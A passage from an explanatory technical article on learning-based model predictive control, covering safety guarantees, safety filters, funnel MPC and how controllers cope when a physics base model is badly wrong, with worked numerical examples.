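| Steps ahead | Possible deviation (m) | Limit on the base model's prediction (m) | The same limit without feedback (m) |
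|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.850 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.636 |
| 6 | 0.197 | 0.803 | 0.007 |
| Many | 0.200 | 0.800 | No room left |

Suppose the machine is at 0.5 metres and the task is to reach 0.9. The learned correction wrongly predicts a push of 0.4 metres back towards zero. On the corrected model, the best command is 0.7, because $0.6+0.7-0.4=0.9$. But the base model predicts 1.3 metres for that command, above its limit of 0.9. The largest command that passes the check is 0.3, for which the base model predicts exactly 0.9. The machine then lands between 0.8 and 1.0, so it stays within its limit despite the bad correction.

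### Why the guarantee doesn't depend on the learning

Aswani and colleagues prove that if an acceptable plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, and the machine never leaves its limits. The proof reuses the old plan. After one step, the machine is at most 0.1 metres from where the base model predicted, and feedback halves that deviation to at most 0.05 by the next step. The old plan kept the prediction for that next step below 0.85, and $0.85+0.05=0.90$, which is the limit that now applies one step ahead. The same argument covers the later steps, and the terminal set ensures that an acceptable final step can be added to the old plan.

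This argument doesn't use the learned correction, so it holds however inaccurate the correction is. If the solver runs out of time, the controller can also safely follow the rest of the old plan. Because the constraints are linear, a solver can easily find an acceptable plan even when a complicated correction makes the best plan hard to find.

Although the corrected model is more accurate, using it in the constraints increases the worst-case error unless the correction is guaranteed to be accurate. If the residual and the correction can each be as large as 0.1 metres, the corrected model can be off by 0.2 metres, and the eventual margin doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 metres.

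The guarantee ensures only that the machine stays within its limits. Aswani and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that the machine settles near its target if the correction is small enough. With a large, bad correction, the machine could keep moving within its limits without ever finishing its task.

A perfect correction doesn't remove the margin either. With enough varied data and a learning method able to represent the residual, the commands converge to those of an MPC that has the true dynamics but the same shrunken limits. Suppose the machine at 0.5 metres is pushed steadily towards zero by 0.1 metres, and the correction has learned this exactly. A command of 0.4 would safely bring the machine to 0.9, but the check still allows only 0.3, which brings it to 0.8.

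### Tests on a quadrotor and a compressor

In the quadrotor experiments that Aswani and colleagues summarise, the learner continually adjusted the coefficients in $A$ and $B$. The drone overshot less than with ordinary linear MPC and coped with the ground effect. The researchers then deliberately made the learner unstable so that it learned the wrong dynamics, and the controller still kept the drone from crashing into the ground. This tests the main claim directly, though the paper does not report the number of flights or crashes.

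They also simulated a jet engine's compressor, using a linear base model and a correction learned during operation. The controller reached its operating point faster than linear MPC and performed as well as MPC using the nonlinear equations. It took 0.9 seconds to compute each step, compared with 0.3 for linear MPC.

The calculation is much faster if the correction is linear too. Aswani, Bouffard and colleagues (2014), in *Practical Comparison of Optimization Algorithms for Learning-Based MPC with Linear Models*, timed this version for a quadrotor that needs a new command every 25 milliseconds. Their own solver took 20 milliseconds to plan 10 steps and 30 milliseconds to plan 15 on the type of small computer the drone carries, so it can plan only about a quarter of a second ahead. Other solvers were faster for short plans on a laptop.

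### Predictive safety filters

Learning-based MPC builds the safety check into the planner, but the check can also stand alone. Dennstädt (2026), in *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance*, describes predictive safety filters, which take a command proposed by a learning algorithm, test it against a trusted model, and change it as little as necessary if it is unsafe. With the base model and margins above, a filter would solve

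$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2$$

subject to the same constraints on $\bar x_i$ and $u_i$ and the same terminal set. The later commands $u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$ serve only to establish that a safe continuation exists.

For the machine at 0.5 metres, the filter would pass a proposed command of 0.2 unchanged and reduce 0.7 to 0.3. The result is the same whether the command came from MPC with a corrected model, a network trained by reinforcement learning or a person with a joystick. An engineer can therefore replace the learned controller without redoing the safety proof.

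The drawback is that the controller proposing the commands may not take the limits into account. A planner with the constraints built in can plan a route around an obstacle, while a filter can only alter the commands it receives. If the controller keeps steering toward the obstacle, the machine may get stuck in front of it, safe but unable to complete its task.

### What the guarantee costs

The error bound has to be true. Aswani and colleagues argue that assuming a bound isn't restrictive, because any continuous residual has a largest value over a limited range of states and commands. This shows that a bound exists but doesn't give its value. They suggest estimating it from the errors left after fitting the model, but as with the error bound in *Neural Lander*, the recorded errors may not include the worst one. For the compressor, they calculated a bound from the known nonlinear equations,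 which an engineer with a real machine usually doesn't have, and added a margin chosen by judgement.

A cautious engineer will choose a large bound, which leaves less room to act. In the one-number example, the eventual margin is twice the error bound:

| Error bound per step (m) | Eventual margin (m) | Usable range (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Only the point 0 |
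| 0.6 | 1.2 | None |

In the last row no terminal set exists, so the planner can't start. The margin also depends on how quickly feedback removes a deviation. In the compressor simulation, the slowest-decaying deviation kept 99% of its size from one step to the next, so a persistent error of that kind could grow to about 63 times its one-step size over the 100-step plan.

If the true error exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer holds, though the machine doesn't necessarily fail. Suppose the engineer sets the bound at 0.1 metres but the residual is a steady outward push of 0.3. A planner that operates close to the limit keeps the base model's prediction at 0.9, so the machine sits at 1.2 metres, outside its limit but not diverging. With a push of 0.9, it would land at 1.8 metres. Bringing the base model's prediction back below 0.9 would then require a command of −1.26 or stronger, but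 the strongest available is −1, so no acceptable plan exists.

Some base models have errors too large for any useful bound to cover. For example, if the model has the sign of $b$ reversed, its error at full command is 2 metres per step, twice the distance from the centre to the limit.

### A margin that grows with the observed error

Instead of fixing the margin in advance, a controller can adjust it to the errors it measures. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, do this for MPPI, a form of MPC that simulates thousands of random command sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. After each step, their controller measures the size $s_k$ of the latest prediction error and updates a running average,

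$$\bar s_k=(1-\rho)\,\bar s_{k-1}+\rho\, s_k .$$

As $\bar s_k$ grows, the planner treats obstacles as larger and penalises collisions more heavily. It also samples commands closer to the current plan and spreads the weight more evenly over the samples, because an inaccurate model can't rank them reliably. When predictions improve, all four settings return towards normal. If a learned correction reduced the prediction error, it would also reduce the margin. The margin can't shrink this way in learning-based MPC with a fixed $W$.

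Yoon and Kim tested the method in two simulations, with 50 trials of each controller. In the first, a point mass had to get around an obstacle, and the model left out a 0.9-second lag in the actuators. In the second, a two-link arm had to avoid an obstacle, and the model had the wrong masses and left out a shorter lag.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary MPPI | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Trials that succeeded | 64% | 94% |
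| Point mass | Mean steps in violation | 4.16 | 0.62 |
| Point mass | Mean steps to goal | 233 | 249 |
| Two-link arm | Trials that succeeded | 56% | 96% |
| Two-link arm | Mean steps in violation | 3.08 | 0.10 |
| Two-link arm | Mean steps to goal | 101 | 26 |

The improvements are too large to be due to chance, but it isn't clear that the growing margin caused them. The tests changed all the settings at once and didn't include a controller with a larger fixed margin, which might have done as well. The arm also reached its goal about four times faster and used less than half the control energy. A larger margin around the obstacle wouldn't normally have these effects, so the changes to sampling and weighting probably contributed a good deal.

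The theory assumes that ordinary MPPI is safe with high probability when its model is accurate, that sensor noise is bounded, and that the model error doesn't increase over the planned steps. The last assumption fails for a drone descending into the ground effect. The running average also takes time to respond. With the point mass's setting of $\rho=0.2$, it reaches only two thirds of a sudden new error after five steps.

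The simulations don't use the theoretical margin, which for the point mass would be several hundred times $\bar s_k$ and leave no room to move. Instead, the controller enlarges the obstacle by $\bar s_k$ itself, up to 1 metre. The results are therefore evidence for a sensible rule of thumb, not for the theorem. Yoon and Kim leave hardware tests and learned corrections to future work.

### A backup that needs no model

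Dennstädt replaces the error bound with a second controller that uses no model at all. The task is to keep a measured output $y$, such as a temperature, within a distance $\psi(t)$ of a reference $y_{\text{ref}}(t)$. The permitted band, called a funnel, usually starts wide and narrows. In its simplest form, the model-free controller applies

$$u=-\frac{e}{\psi^2-|e|^2},\qquad e=y-y_{\text{ref}} .$$

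With a funnel of width $\psi=1$, an error of 0.5 produces a command of −0.67, an error of 0.9 produces −4.7, and an error of 0.99 produces about −50. The command grows without limit as the error approaches the funnel's edge, so on a suitable machine the error never reaches it. On its own, this controller can produce violent commands because it can't plan ahead.

Robust funnel MPC adds its command to that of an MPC planner. The planner keeps the *predicted* output $y_M$ inside the funnel, and the model-free controller keeps the real output close to the prediction:

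$$|y-y_M|<\psi-|y_M-y_{\text{ref}}| .$$

If the funnel allows a deviation of 4 degrees from the reference and the prediction is 3 degrees from the reference, the real temperature must stay within 1 degree of the prediction. The two distances then add up to at most 4 degrees, so the real temperature also stays inside the funnel, however inaccurate the model's predictions are.

This requires assumptions about the machine, but no bound on the model error. A strong enough command must always be able to move the output in a consistent direction. The machine's unmeasured internal motion must stay bounded as long as the output does. The model and the machine must be of the same order, meaning the command acts on the same derivative of the output in both (a drone's thrust, for instance, acts on the second derivative of its height). The controller must measure the output and its lower derivatives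 continuously, and the error must start inside the funnel.

In one simulation, a chemical reactor had to heat up from 270 kelvin to about 337, while the temperature tolerance narrowed from 24 kelvin to 4. The MPC planner's model was a linear approximation accurate only near the final temperature. With the planner alone, the temperature went outside the tolerance during heating. Adding the model-free controller kept it within the tolerance. When the planner also reset its model to the measured temperature at every step, the model-free controller was inactive most of the time after the initial phase.

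In another simulation, a car carrying a sprung mass had to follow a moving target. The error again stayed inside the funnel, even though the model gave the car's mass as 6 instead of 4 and the spring constant as 3 instead of 2. Without resets, however, the combined command fluctuated widely, with sharp peaks.

Dennstädt then added learning and started the reactor with what the thesis calls "no model". A linear model, refitted every few steps, gradually took over from the model-free controller. With a refit every five steps, the model-free controller had to intervene throughout the run, but with a refit every three steps it was mostly inactive once the reactor reached its final temperature. The learning method may choose only models that the planner can keep inside the funnel with commands below a fixed limit, so a bad fit can't make the planner's own commands arbitrarily large.

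"No model" is a slight exaggeration, because the starting model leaves out the whole chemical reaction but has the effect of the command exactly right. In the starting model, the temperature changes at a rate equal to the command, and the command has the same coefficient of 1 in the true reactor equation. The theory allows for a machine whose direction of response is unknown, by using a gain that switches sign as it grows, but these simulations assume that the engineer knows the direction.

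The thesis gives no explicit advance limit on the size of the model-free controller's command in the version of robust funnel MPC described here, which measures continuously. It derives one for a version of the model-free controller that measures and acts only at set intervals, but that limit is very conservative and covers a narrower class of machines. A real heater or motor has a maximum output, and if the controller needs more than that to keep the error inside the funnel, the guarantee no longer applies. Noise is also a problem because it makes derivatives hard to measure and has the greatest effect near the funnel's edge, where a small change in the measured error causes a large change in the command.

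## When the physics model is badly wrong

A safety check based on the physics model needs a bound on that model's error, and a small correction is safe only if the base model already works. Neither condition holds when the base model is badly wrong, which can happen in four ways. The equations may have the right form but poor constants, or they may leave out a large force. They may leave out a variable that affects the motion, such as the state of a motor. Or they may describe a different regime from the one the machine is in, sometimes with the direction of an effect reversed. How well a learned correction can repair the model depends heavily on the type of error.

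### Wrong constants

In the ball-and-paddle simulation, Zhang and colleagues used a series of increasingly inaccurate bounce formulas as base models. They trained a correction for each, using the same data and number of training iterations. They then ran the controller on 50 combinations of target and limits, with each formula alone and with its correction. The corrected models had a lower mean error and more consistent results.

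The paper plots the mean error for this sweep, with a band of half a standard deviation on either side. The plot doesn't include failure counts or a full model, so it can't show when the formula stops being worth using.

As a rough estimate, if the paddle is still and the ball leaves it at speed $v$, a tilt error of $\theta$ turns the predicted direction by $2\theta$ and leaves a residual of size $2v\sin\theta$. The residual is about 20% of the ball's speed at 0.1 radians (6 degrees) and 40% at 0.2 radians (11 degrees). It reaches 100% at 30 degrees, where the formula is no more accurate than a prediction of zero. But the simplified control loop stops settling at about 15 degrees. Between 15 and 30 degrees, the formula would therefore fail as the controller's only model, but correcting it would still leave less to learn than starting from scratch.

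A physics model can predict poorly even when its constants are correct. *Hybrid Dynamics Modeling for a Flexible 2-DoF Robotic Arm* (2026) compared three ways to predict the joint torques of a flexible arm: physics equations with the true constants, the same equations with constants fitted to data, and a model with no physics. The equations with the true constants were clearly the least accurate. Some of the fitted constants overstated the arm's inertia, probably because they were compensating for something missing from the equations. Adding a learned residual correction to the equations with the true constants made them about as accurate as the others. The model without physics performed about as well as the fitted equations with a correction, so the physics added little accuracy for this arm.

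The harm from a wrong constant also depends on how strongly training favours the physics. *Modeling Batch Crystallization under Uncertainty Using Physics-informed Machine Learning* (2026) trained a network with a penalty for violating physics equations, instead of adding a correction to a base model. The equations contained a solubility model that didn't match the data. A moderate penalty still helped a great deal, and the mean squared test error fell below $10^{-4}$ with 60 training runs. When the penalty was too heavy, the error rose visibly with more than 40 runs.

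This is a trade-off between bias and variance. Wrong physics pulls every prediction in the wrong direction, but it also stops the network from fitting noise, which is the greater danger when data are scarce. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) derives an error bound for models trained this way. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it has the form

$$\frac{\text{physics error}}{\lambda}+\frac{\text{noise}\times\lambda}{n},$$

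where $n$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ is the weight on fitting the data. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the influence of the wrong physics but lets in more noise. With more samples, the engineer can afford a larger $\lambda$, so bad physics matters less as data accumulate. The size penalty on a learned correction involves a similar trade-off.

### A missing force

A correction can supply even a large missing force if the force depends only on the measured state and the command. In the quadrotor simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the ground effect could increase each propeller's thrust by as much as half, and the base model left it out. Because the extra force is proportional to the thrust, it acts like an error in $\hat b$, the estimated effect of a command. In the one-number machine, a true effect of $1.5\hat b$ multiplies the deviation by $-0.6$ at each step, so the loop still settles.

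Some missing forces also matter only in part of the task. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the same paper's sliding-object test, the controller only has to push in the right direction while the object is far from the target. The missing friction becomes important near the target, where the object has to stop without overshooting.

*HyCOP* (2026) compares a corrected physics model with a fully learned one, though for prediction and not control. The task was to predict how a substance spreads through a moving fluid while reacting. The physics solver covered the flow and the spreading but omitted the reaction. Its error was 0.181, and adding a learned residual reduced this to 0.044. The system applied the residual mainly where the reaction was strong. A network trained on the complete process without physics had an error of 0.189, about the same as the incomplete solver alone.

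### A missing state variable

A correction can't compensate for a variable that it has no information about. Suppose commands to the one-number machine take effect one step late, so that

$$x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_{t-1},$$

while the base model assumes that they act immediately and predicts $1.2x_t+u_t$. The residual is $u_{t-1}-u_t$, but a correction that sees only $x_t$ and $u_t$ doesn't know the previous command.

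If the engineer records the data with independent random commands that average zero, the current state and command contain no information about $u_{t-1}$. The best available correction is then $-u_t$, which makes the corrected model $1.2x_t$. This halves the mean squared prediction error, but the model is useless for control because it now predicts that commands have no effect. A full model with the same two inputs would also learn $1.2x_t$.

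More data wouldn't help, but adding the previous command as an input would let either model learn the exact motion. The corrected models of Teng's simulated car and of the structure with slipping pillars both included this kind of memory. Yu and colleagues say their own method can't recover hidden behaviour that unfolds over several steps, because it corrects one transition at a time.

The delay also makes the base model unsafe to use without a learned correction. Its controller applies $u_t=-1.2x_t$, which on the delayed machine produces swings that grow by about 10% a step. A weaker command of $-0.4x_t$ would make them shrink by about 37% a step. An engineer who suspects a hidden delay can therefore often prevent failure by lowering the feedback gain before learning a correction.

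### Equations for the wrong regime

Equations can be accurate under some conditions and almost worthless under others. Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, demonstrated this with a simulated pendulum driven by a torque $u$. The true equation and the base model were

$$\ddot x+2\zeta\omega_0\dot x+\omega_0^2\sin x=u,\qquad \ddot x+2\zeta\omega_0\dot x+\omega_0^2x=u,$$

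where $x$ is the angle from the bottom, $\zeta$ sets the damping and $\omega_0=2$ is the natural frequency of small swings. Replacing $\sin x$ with $x$ is accurate for small angles. But gravity on the real pendulum can balance a steady torque of at most 4. At a torque of 5, the base model predicts that the pendulum will come to rest at about 72 degrees, whereas the real one goes over the top.

Kuang and Lin fitted the damping using a sine-wave torque, then trained a correction on the response to a random torque and tested it on the response to another random torque. They added the correction to the pendulum's predicted horizontal position, not to its equation of motion. The table gives the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the size of the real output.

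| Largest torque | Data | Physics alone | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Training | 12.08% | 5.24% |
| 4 | Test | 12.45% | 6.25% |
| 10 | Training | 99.84% | 76.42% |
| 10 | Test | 88.76% | 81.83% |

The correction halved the error at the smaller torque, but at the larger one both models were close to useless, since always predicting zero would give an error of 100%.

Kuang and Lin wanted the correction to fail when the physics model is badly wrong, so they designed it to be unable to imitate that model. When the torque is a sine wave, the physics model, a linear equation, responds at the same frequency. The correction uses polynomials that turn a wave of a chosen amplitude into waves at three, five, seven and more times that frequency. The product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero over time, so the correction can't reproduce any part of the physics model's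 output or hide a wrong damping constant. Refitting the damping constant after adding the correction changed it by only 0.047%.

They argue that a powerful learned model "should not be able to conceal misconceived physics". Scientists use physics to explain what they observe, and a hybrid model that fits the data despite wrong equations makes those equations look like a valid explanation. With a poor fit, the engineer at least knows that the equations are wrong.

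The experiment is weaker evidence for the design than it may appear. The correction received the torque but not the pendulum's angle, so it had little information about whether the pendulum had gone over the top. The frequencies also separate exactly only for sine waves of the chosen amplitude, but the final tests used random torques. Without a more flexible correction for comparison, it's unclear how much of the failure came from the special design and how much from a model that was too limited.

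A flexible correction can improve control without explaining what the equations got wrong, as long as the machine stays within the range of the training data. If the correction reduces the prediction error from 90% to 5% throughout that range, the machine should work better. Outside that range, the correction may shrink towards zero, leaving the controller to rely on the inaccurate physics model. For example, when a pendulum points straight up, the base model predicts a strong pull back towards the bottom ($4\pi$, or about 12.6), but gravity exerts no turning force there.

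An engineer can use a flexible correction and still monitor the base model's error separately to see how much the predictions depend on the learned correction.

### The wrong sign

If the target is $\sin x$ and the base model has the sign reversed, $-\sin x$, the residual is $2\sin x$, which is harder to learn than $\sin x$ from scratch. The residual is twice as steep as the target, so by Liang and colleagues' formula for the number of straight pieces a network needs, the worst-case count doubles from 50 to 100 on the interval from 0 to 10 with an allowed area of 0.5. By the square-root rule for smooth curves, an actual sine wave should need only about 41% more pieces.

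More generally, a base model of $c\sin x$ leaves a residual of $(1-c)\sin x$, which is smaller than the target only if $c$ is between 0 and 2. This range differs from the range of estimates that keep a controller stable, as the one-number machine illustrates:

| Estimate $\hat b$ | Factor per step with the base model alone | Size of residual relative to the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5b$ | −1.2, diverges | 0.5 |
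| $3b$ | 0.8, settles | 2 |
| $-b$ | 2.4, diverges | 2 |

The estimate $0.5b$ can't control the machine, but it leaves less to learn than starting without a physics model. The estimate $3b$ controls the machine adequately but leaves more to learn than starting without one. The reversed estimate is bad for both control and learning.

With good data, a correction can still repair a reversed sign. If training penalises the correction's size with a weight of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the corrected estimate is $0.82b$, compared with $0.91b$ for a full model trained with the same penalty. Both estimates give a stable loop. The loop can become unstable away from the data, where a Gaussian process's correction fades. The corrected model needs at least 77% of its correction to keep the loop stable, while a full model needs only 55% of its learned effect.

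If the learned part fades completely, the full model predicts that commands do nothing. A planner that penalises large commands would then send none, and the machine's deviation from its target would grow by 20% a step. A planner using the reversed base model would instead push the machine away from its target, multiplying the deviation by 2.4.

Safeguards that protect a good physics model can also stop the learned correction from fixing a bad one. To bring $-b$ into the stable range, the correction must add at least $1.55b$, so a cap of $0.9b$ would leave the loop unstable. *Neural Lander*'s slope limit keeps the predicted effect of the motors in the direction given by the physics model, even if that direction is wrong. Even the funnel MPC simulations relied on knowing which way a command moves the output.

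### A wrong term in place of the right one

A base model can also contain a term that doesn't belong, so the correction has to cancel that term as well as supply the right one. Yu and colleagues describe such a case for their method, MaDE. MaDE takes a proposed next state for a vehicle, infers the command that would produce it, and recomputes the state with a corrected physics model. In one simulation, the simulated vehicle had tyre forces and could slip sideways, but the base model computed its motion from geometry alone.

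The geometric model calculates how fast the car turns from its speed and steering angle. In the true system, the car's heading changes at its current rate of rotation, which is part of the measured state. Suppose a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase is travelling straight at 10 metres per second when the driver turns the wheels by 0.1 radians. The geometric model immediately predicts a rotation rate of 0.37 radians per second, but the real car has not yet begun to rotate. The correction must first cancel the 0.37, then follow the measured rotation as it builds up. It must also supply the changes in sideways speed and rotation rate, which the geometric model sets to zero. A penalty that keeps the correction small makes it harder to learn these adjustments.

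Removing the correction made the vehicle's motion more consistent with the true dynamics, contrary to what Yu and colleagues expected. The average inconsistency fell from 0.374 to 0.305, and it fell in all five training runs. However, the output was closer to the original simulated path with the correction, at an average distance of 5.20 compared with 5.50 without it. This gap is about the size of the variation between training runs, so it's only modest evidence of a benefit.

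The unexpected result may be due less to the penalty than to errors in inferring the commands. Yu and colleagues don't give the method the true commands, so it has to infer them while it learns the correction. Its error in the inferred steering was 2.2 times the normal variation in steering, worse than always guessing the average. A fixed formula had an error of 0.92 times that variation. When they used the fixed formula but kept the learned correction, the inconsistency with the true dynamics fell to 0.193, the lowest of any version they tested.

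The result therefore suggests that learning a correction together with unknown commands can go wrong, because an error in one can hide an error in the other. It doesn't show that correcting this base model is a mistake. A robot usually records its own commands, so it avoids this problem. The experiment also involved no controller, so it gives no evidence about failures.

### Using the model only for directions

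A badly wrong model may still predict the direction in which a command changes the result. The University of Minnesota's *Learning from Reality Without Giving Up the Model* describes a method, GRILC, that uses only this information from the model. The machine attempts a task and records what happens. GRILC then uses the simplified model to work out how to change the commands for the next attempt. It doesn't learn a residual, and it never relies on the model to predict the machine's path.

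This belongs to an older family of methods called iterative learning control. *Regret Analysis of Online Gradient Descent-based Iterative Learning Control with Model Mismatch* (2022) gives the basic calculation. If the output is $y=Hu$, where $u$ is the whole sequence of commands, the exact gradient of the tracking cost requires the machine's true response $H$. The engineer doesn't know $H$ and substitutes the response $M$ of a nominal model. With a target output $y^*$ and a weighting matrix $Q$, and leaving out any penalty on the commands, the update is

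$$u\leftarrow u-\eta\,M^\top Q\,(y-y^*).$$

The model appears only in $M^\top$, while the miss $y-y^*$ comes from a measurement.

Suppose the output is one number, the true response is 1 and the model's response is 5. With $Q=1$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, each attempt multiplies the miss by $1-0.1\times5\times1=0.5$, so the miss shrinks toward zero even though the model overstates the effect of a command fivefold. If the model's response is −1 instead, each attempt multiplies the miss by 1.1. With small enough steps, the miss shrinks even if the model's response is far too large, but it grows at any step size if the sign is wrong.

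*On the Effectiveness of Iterative Learning Control* (2021) finds a related advantage in linear systems. Its bound on the error in the feedback rule at a single step depends on how wrongly the model predicts the effect of commands and on the error in the predicted future cost. The model's error in predicting how the machine moves without commands affects the bound only through that future cost, because iterative learning control uses the real machine's motion directly.

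According to the University of Minnesota article, GRILC remained effective in simulations of a racing car despite very large errors in mass and inertia, and it compared very favourably with MPC. A physical one-tenth-scale car also learned to drive faster over successive attempts. A later method, EHGO, removes the need to start every attempt from the same state. It stores simulated and real trajectories, picks relevant ones for a new starting point and improves them with GRILC. In tests on a pendulum, a car and a quadcopter with deliberately mismatched models, EHGO adapted quickly and did very well against a widely used reinforcement-learning method.

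The article gives no failure counts and no figures for these comparisons. Most of its examples are errors in constants, such as mass and inertia, which change the size of a command's effect more often than its direction. The real machine also has to survive its early attempts, which is easier for a small car than for a drone near the ground.

### Keeping a set of possible models

An engineer who doesn't trust any single base model can start with a set of possible ones. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) develops a method that picks one model consistent with all the data so far and uses a controller designed to tolerate small errors in that model. When a new measurement rules the model out, the method picks another, changing the choice no more than it has to.

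For example, suppose the engineer knows that $b$, the effect of a command on the one-number machine, is between 0.5 and 2 in size but doesn't know its sign, and that outside disturbances never exceed 0.1. The machine starts at 0.5, and the controller assumes $b=1$ and issues a command of −0.6. With no disturbance, this command would bring the machine to zero if $b$ were 1, but if $b$ is −1, the machine moves to 1.2. This measurement implies that $b$ is between −1.17 and −0.83, so the controller won't push in the wrong direction again.

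Ho and colleagues prove limits on how many times in total such a controller can violate its requirements and on how far the machine can stray. Both limits grow with the size of the set of models. In 900 simulated problems with widely varying parameters, noise and disturbances, their controller swung up a pole on a cart and did only slightly worse than the best controller with access to the true model.

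The guarantees require the set to contain the true dynamics, including any bounded disturbances. The engineer also needs a controller that works for every model in the set. The method therefore works well when the physics model has wrong constants, or a wrong sign if the set includes both signs. It doesn't help with a missing state variable unless some of the models contain that variable. A large deviation caused by an early mistake can also destroy some machines, such as a drone flying just above the floor.

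### Testing whether to drop the physics

An engineer can begin by comparing the residual with the motion it is supposed to help predict. Since many full models predict the change in state, a useful ratio is

$$\frac{\text{typical size of }x_{t+1}-\hat f(x_t,u_t)}{\text{typical size of }x_{t+1}-x_t}.$$

A ratio well below 1 means that the physics model predicts much better than assuming nothing moves. A ratio near or above 1 is a reason to drop or repair the base model. The engineer should calculate the ratio separately for each part of the state and each operating condition. For example, Kuang and Lin's base model would look acceptable on gentle swings but useless on violent ones, while the geometric car model may predict forward speed well and rotation badly. Comparing predictions over longer intervals keeps sensor noise from dominating the ratio.

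Before dropping a model with a high ratio, the engineer should try multiplying its predicted change by a fitted constant. If the target is $\sin x$ and the base model predicts $-\sin x$, a constant of −1 removes the residual, because the model was wrong only in sign. But if the predicted and measured changes both average zero and have a correlation of 0.6, rescaling still leaves a residual 80% as large as the measured change.

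A second test is to run the controller with the base model alone, in simulation or under safe conditions. If the controller fails, the engineer can't assume a small correction is harmless, and a safety filter shouldn't use that base model without a proven error bound. But failure alone isn't a good reason to discard the physics. The wheeled racing robot never completed a clean lap at its higher speed limits with the base model alone, but it completed every lap with a correction.

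A poor starting point can still limit performance after a correction is learned. *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (2025) trained corrections to two versions of a robot's control policy, one trained for 100 steps and the other for 3,000. The correction to the better policy learned faster and reached higher final performance. These corrections changed the robot's actions, not a physics model, so the result only suggests that corrections to physics models would behave the same way.

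The most direct test is to train a full model and a corrected model on the same data and compare them. Both models should have the same inputs, network size and loss function, and the engineer should train each several times from different random starts. The test data should come from whole runs kept out of training, including some that are faster or more heavily loaded. If the engineer instead picks test samples at random from the training runs, the training data will contain nearly identical states, which hides any benefit the physics might have in new conditions.

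If the full model is consistently more accurate on such data, the physics is probably doing more harm than good. The neural network alone was the most accurate model on Seber and Braatz's larger data set, where the mechanistic equations were weaker, and for one of the bathrooms in the Swiss apartment. Neither study made the base model steadily worse until the full model became more accurate, so they don't give a general threshold.

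Lower prediction error isn't enough reason to choose a model for control, as the delayed machine shows. The engineer should also check that each model correctly predicts the effect of changing a command, for example by applying two different commands from nearly the same state and comparing the results with its predictions. If both models pass, the engineer should then run them in closed loop on the same tasks and count failures.
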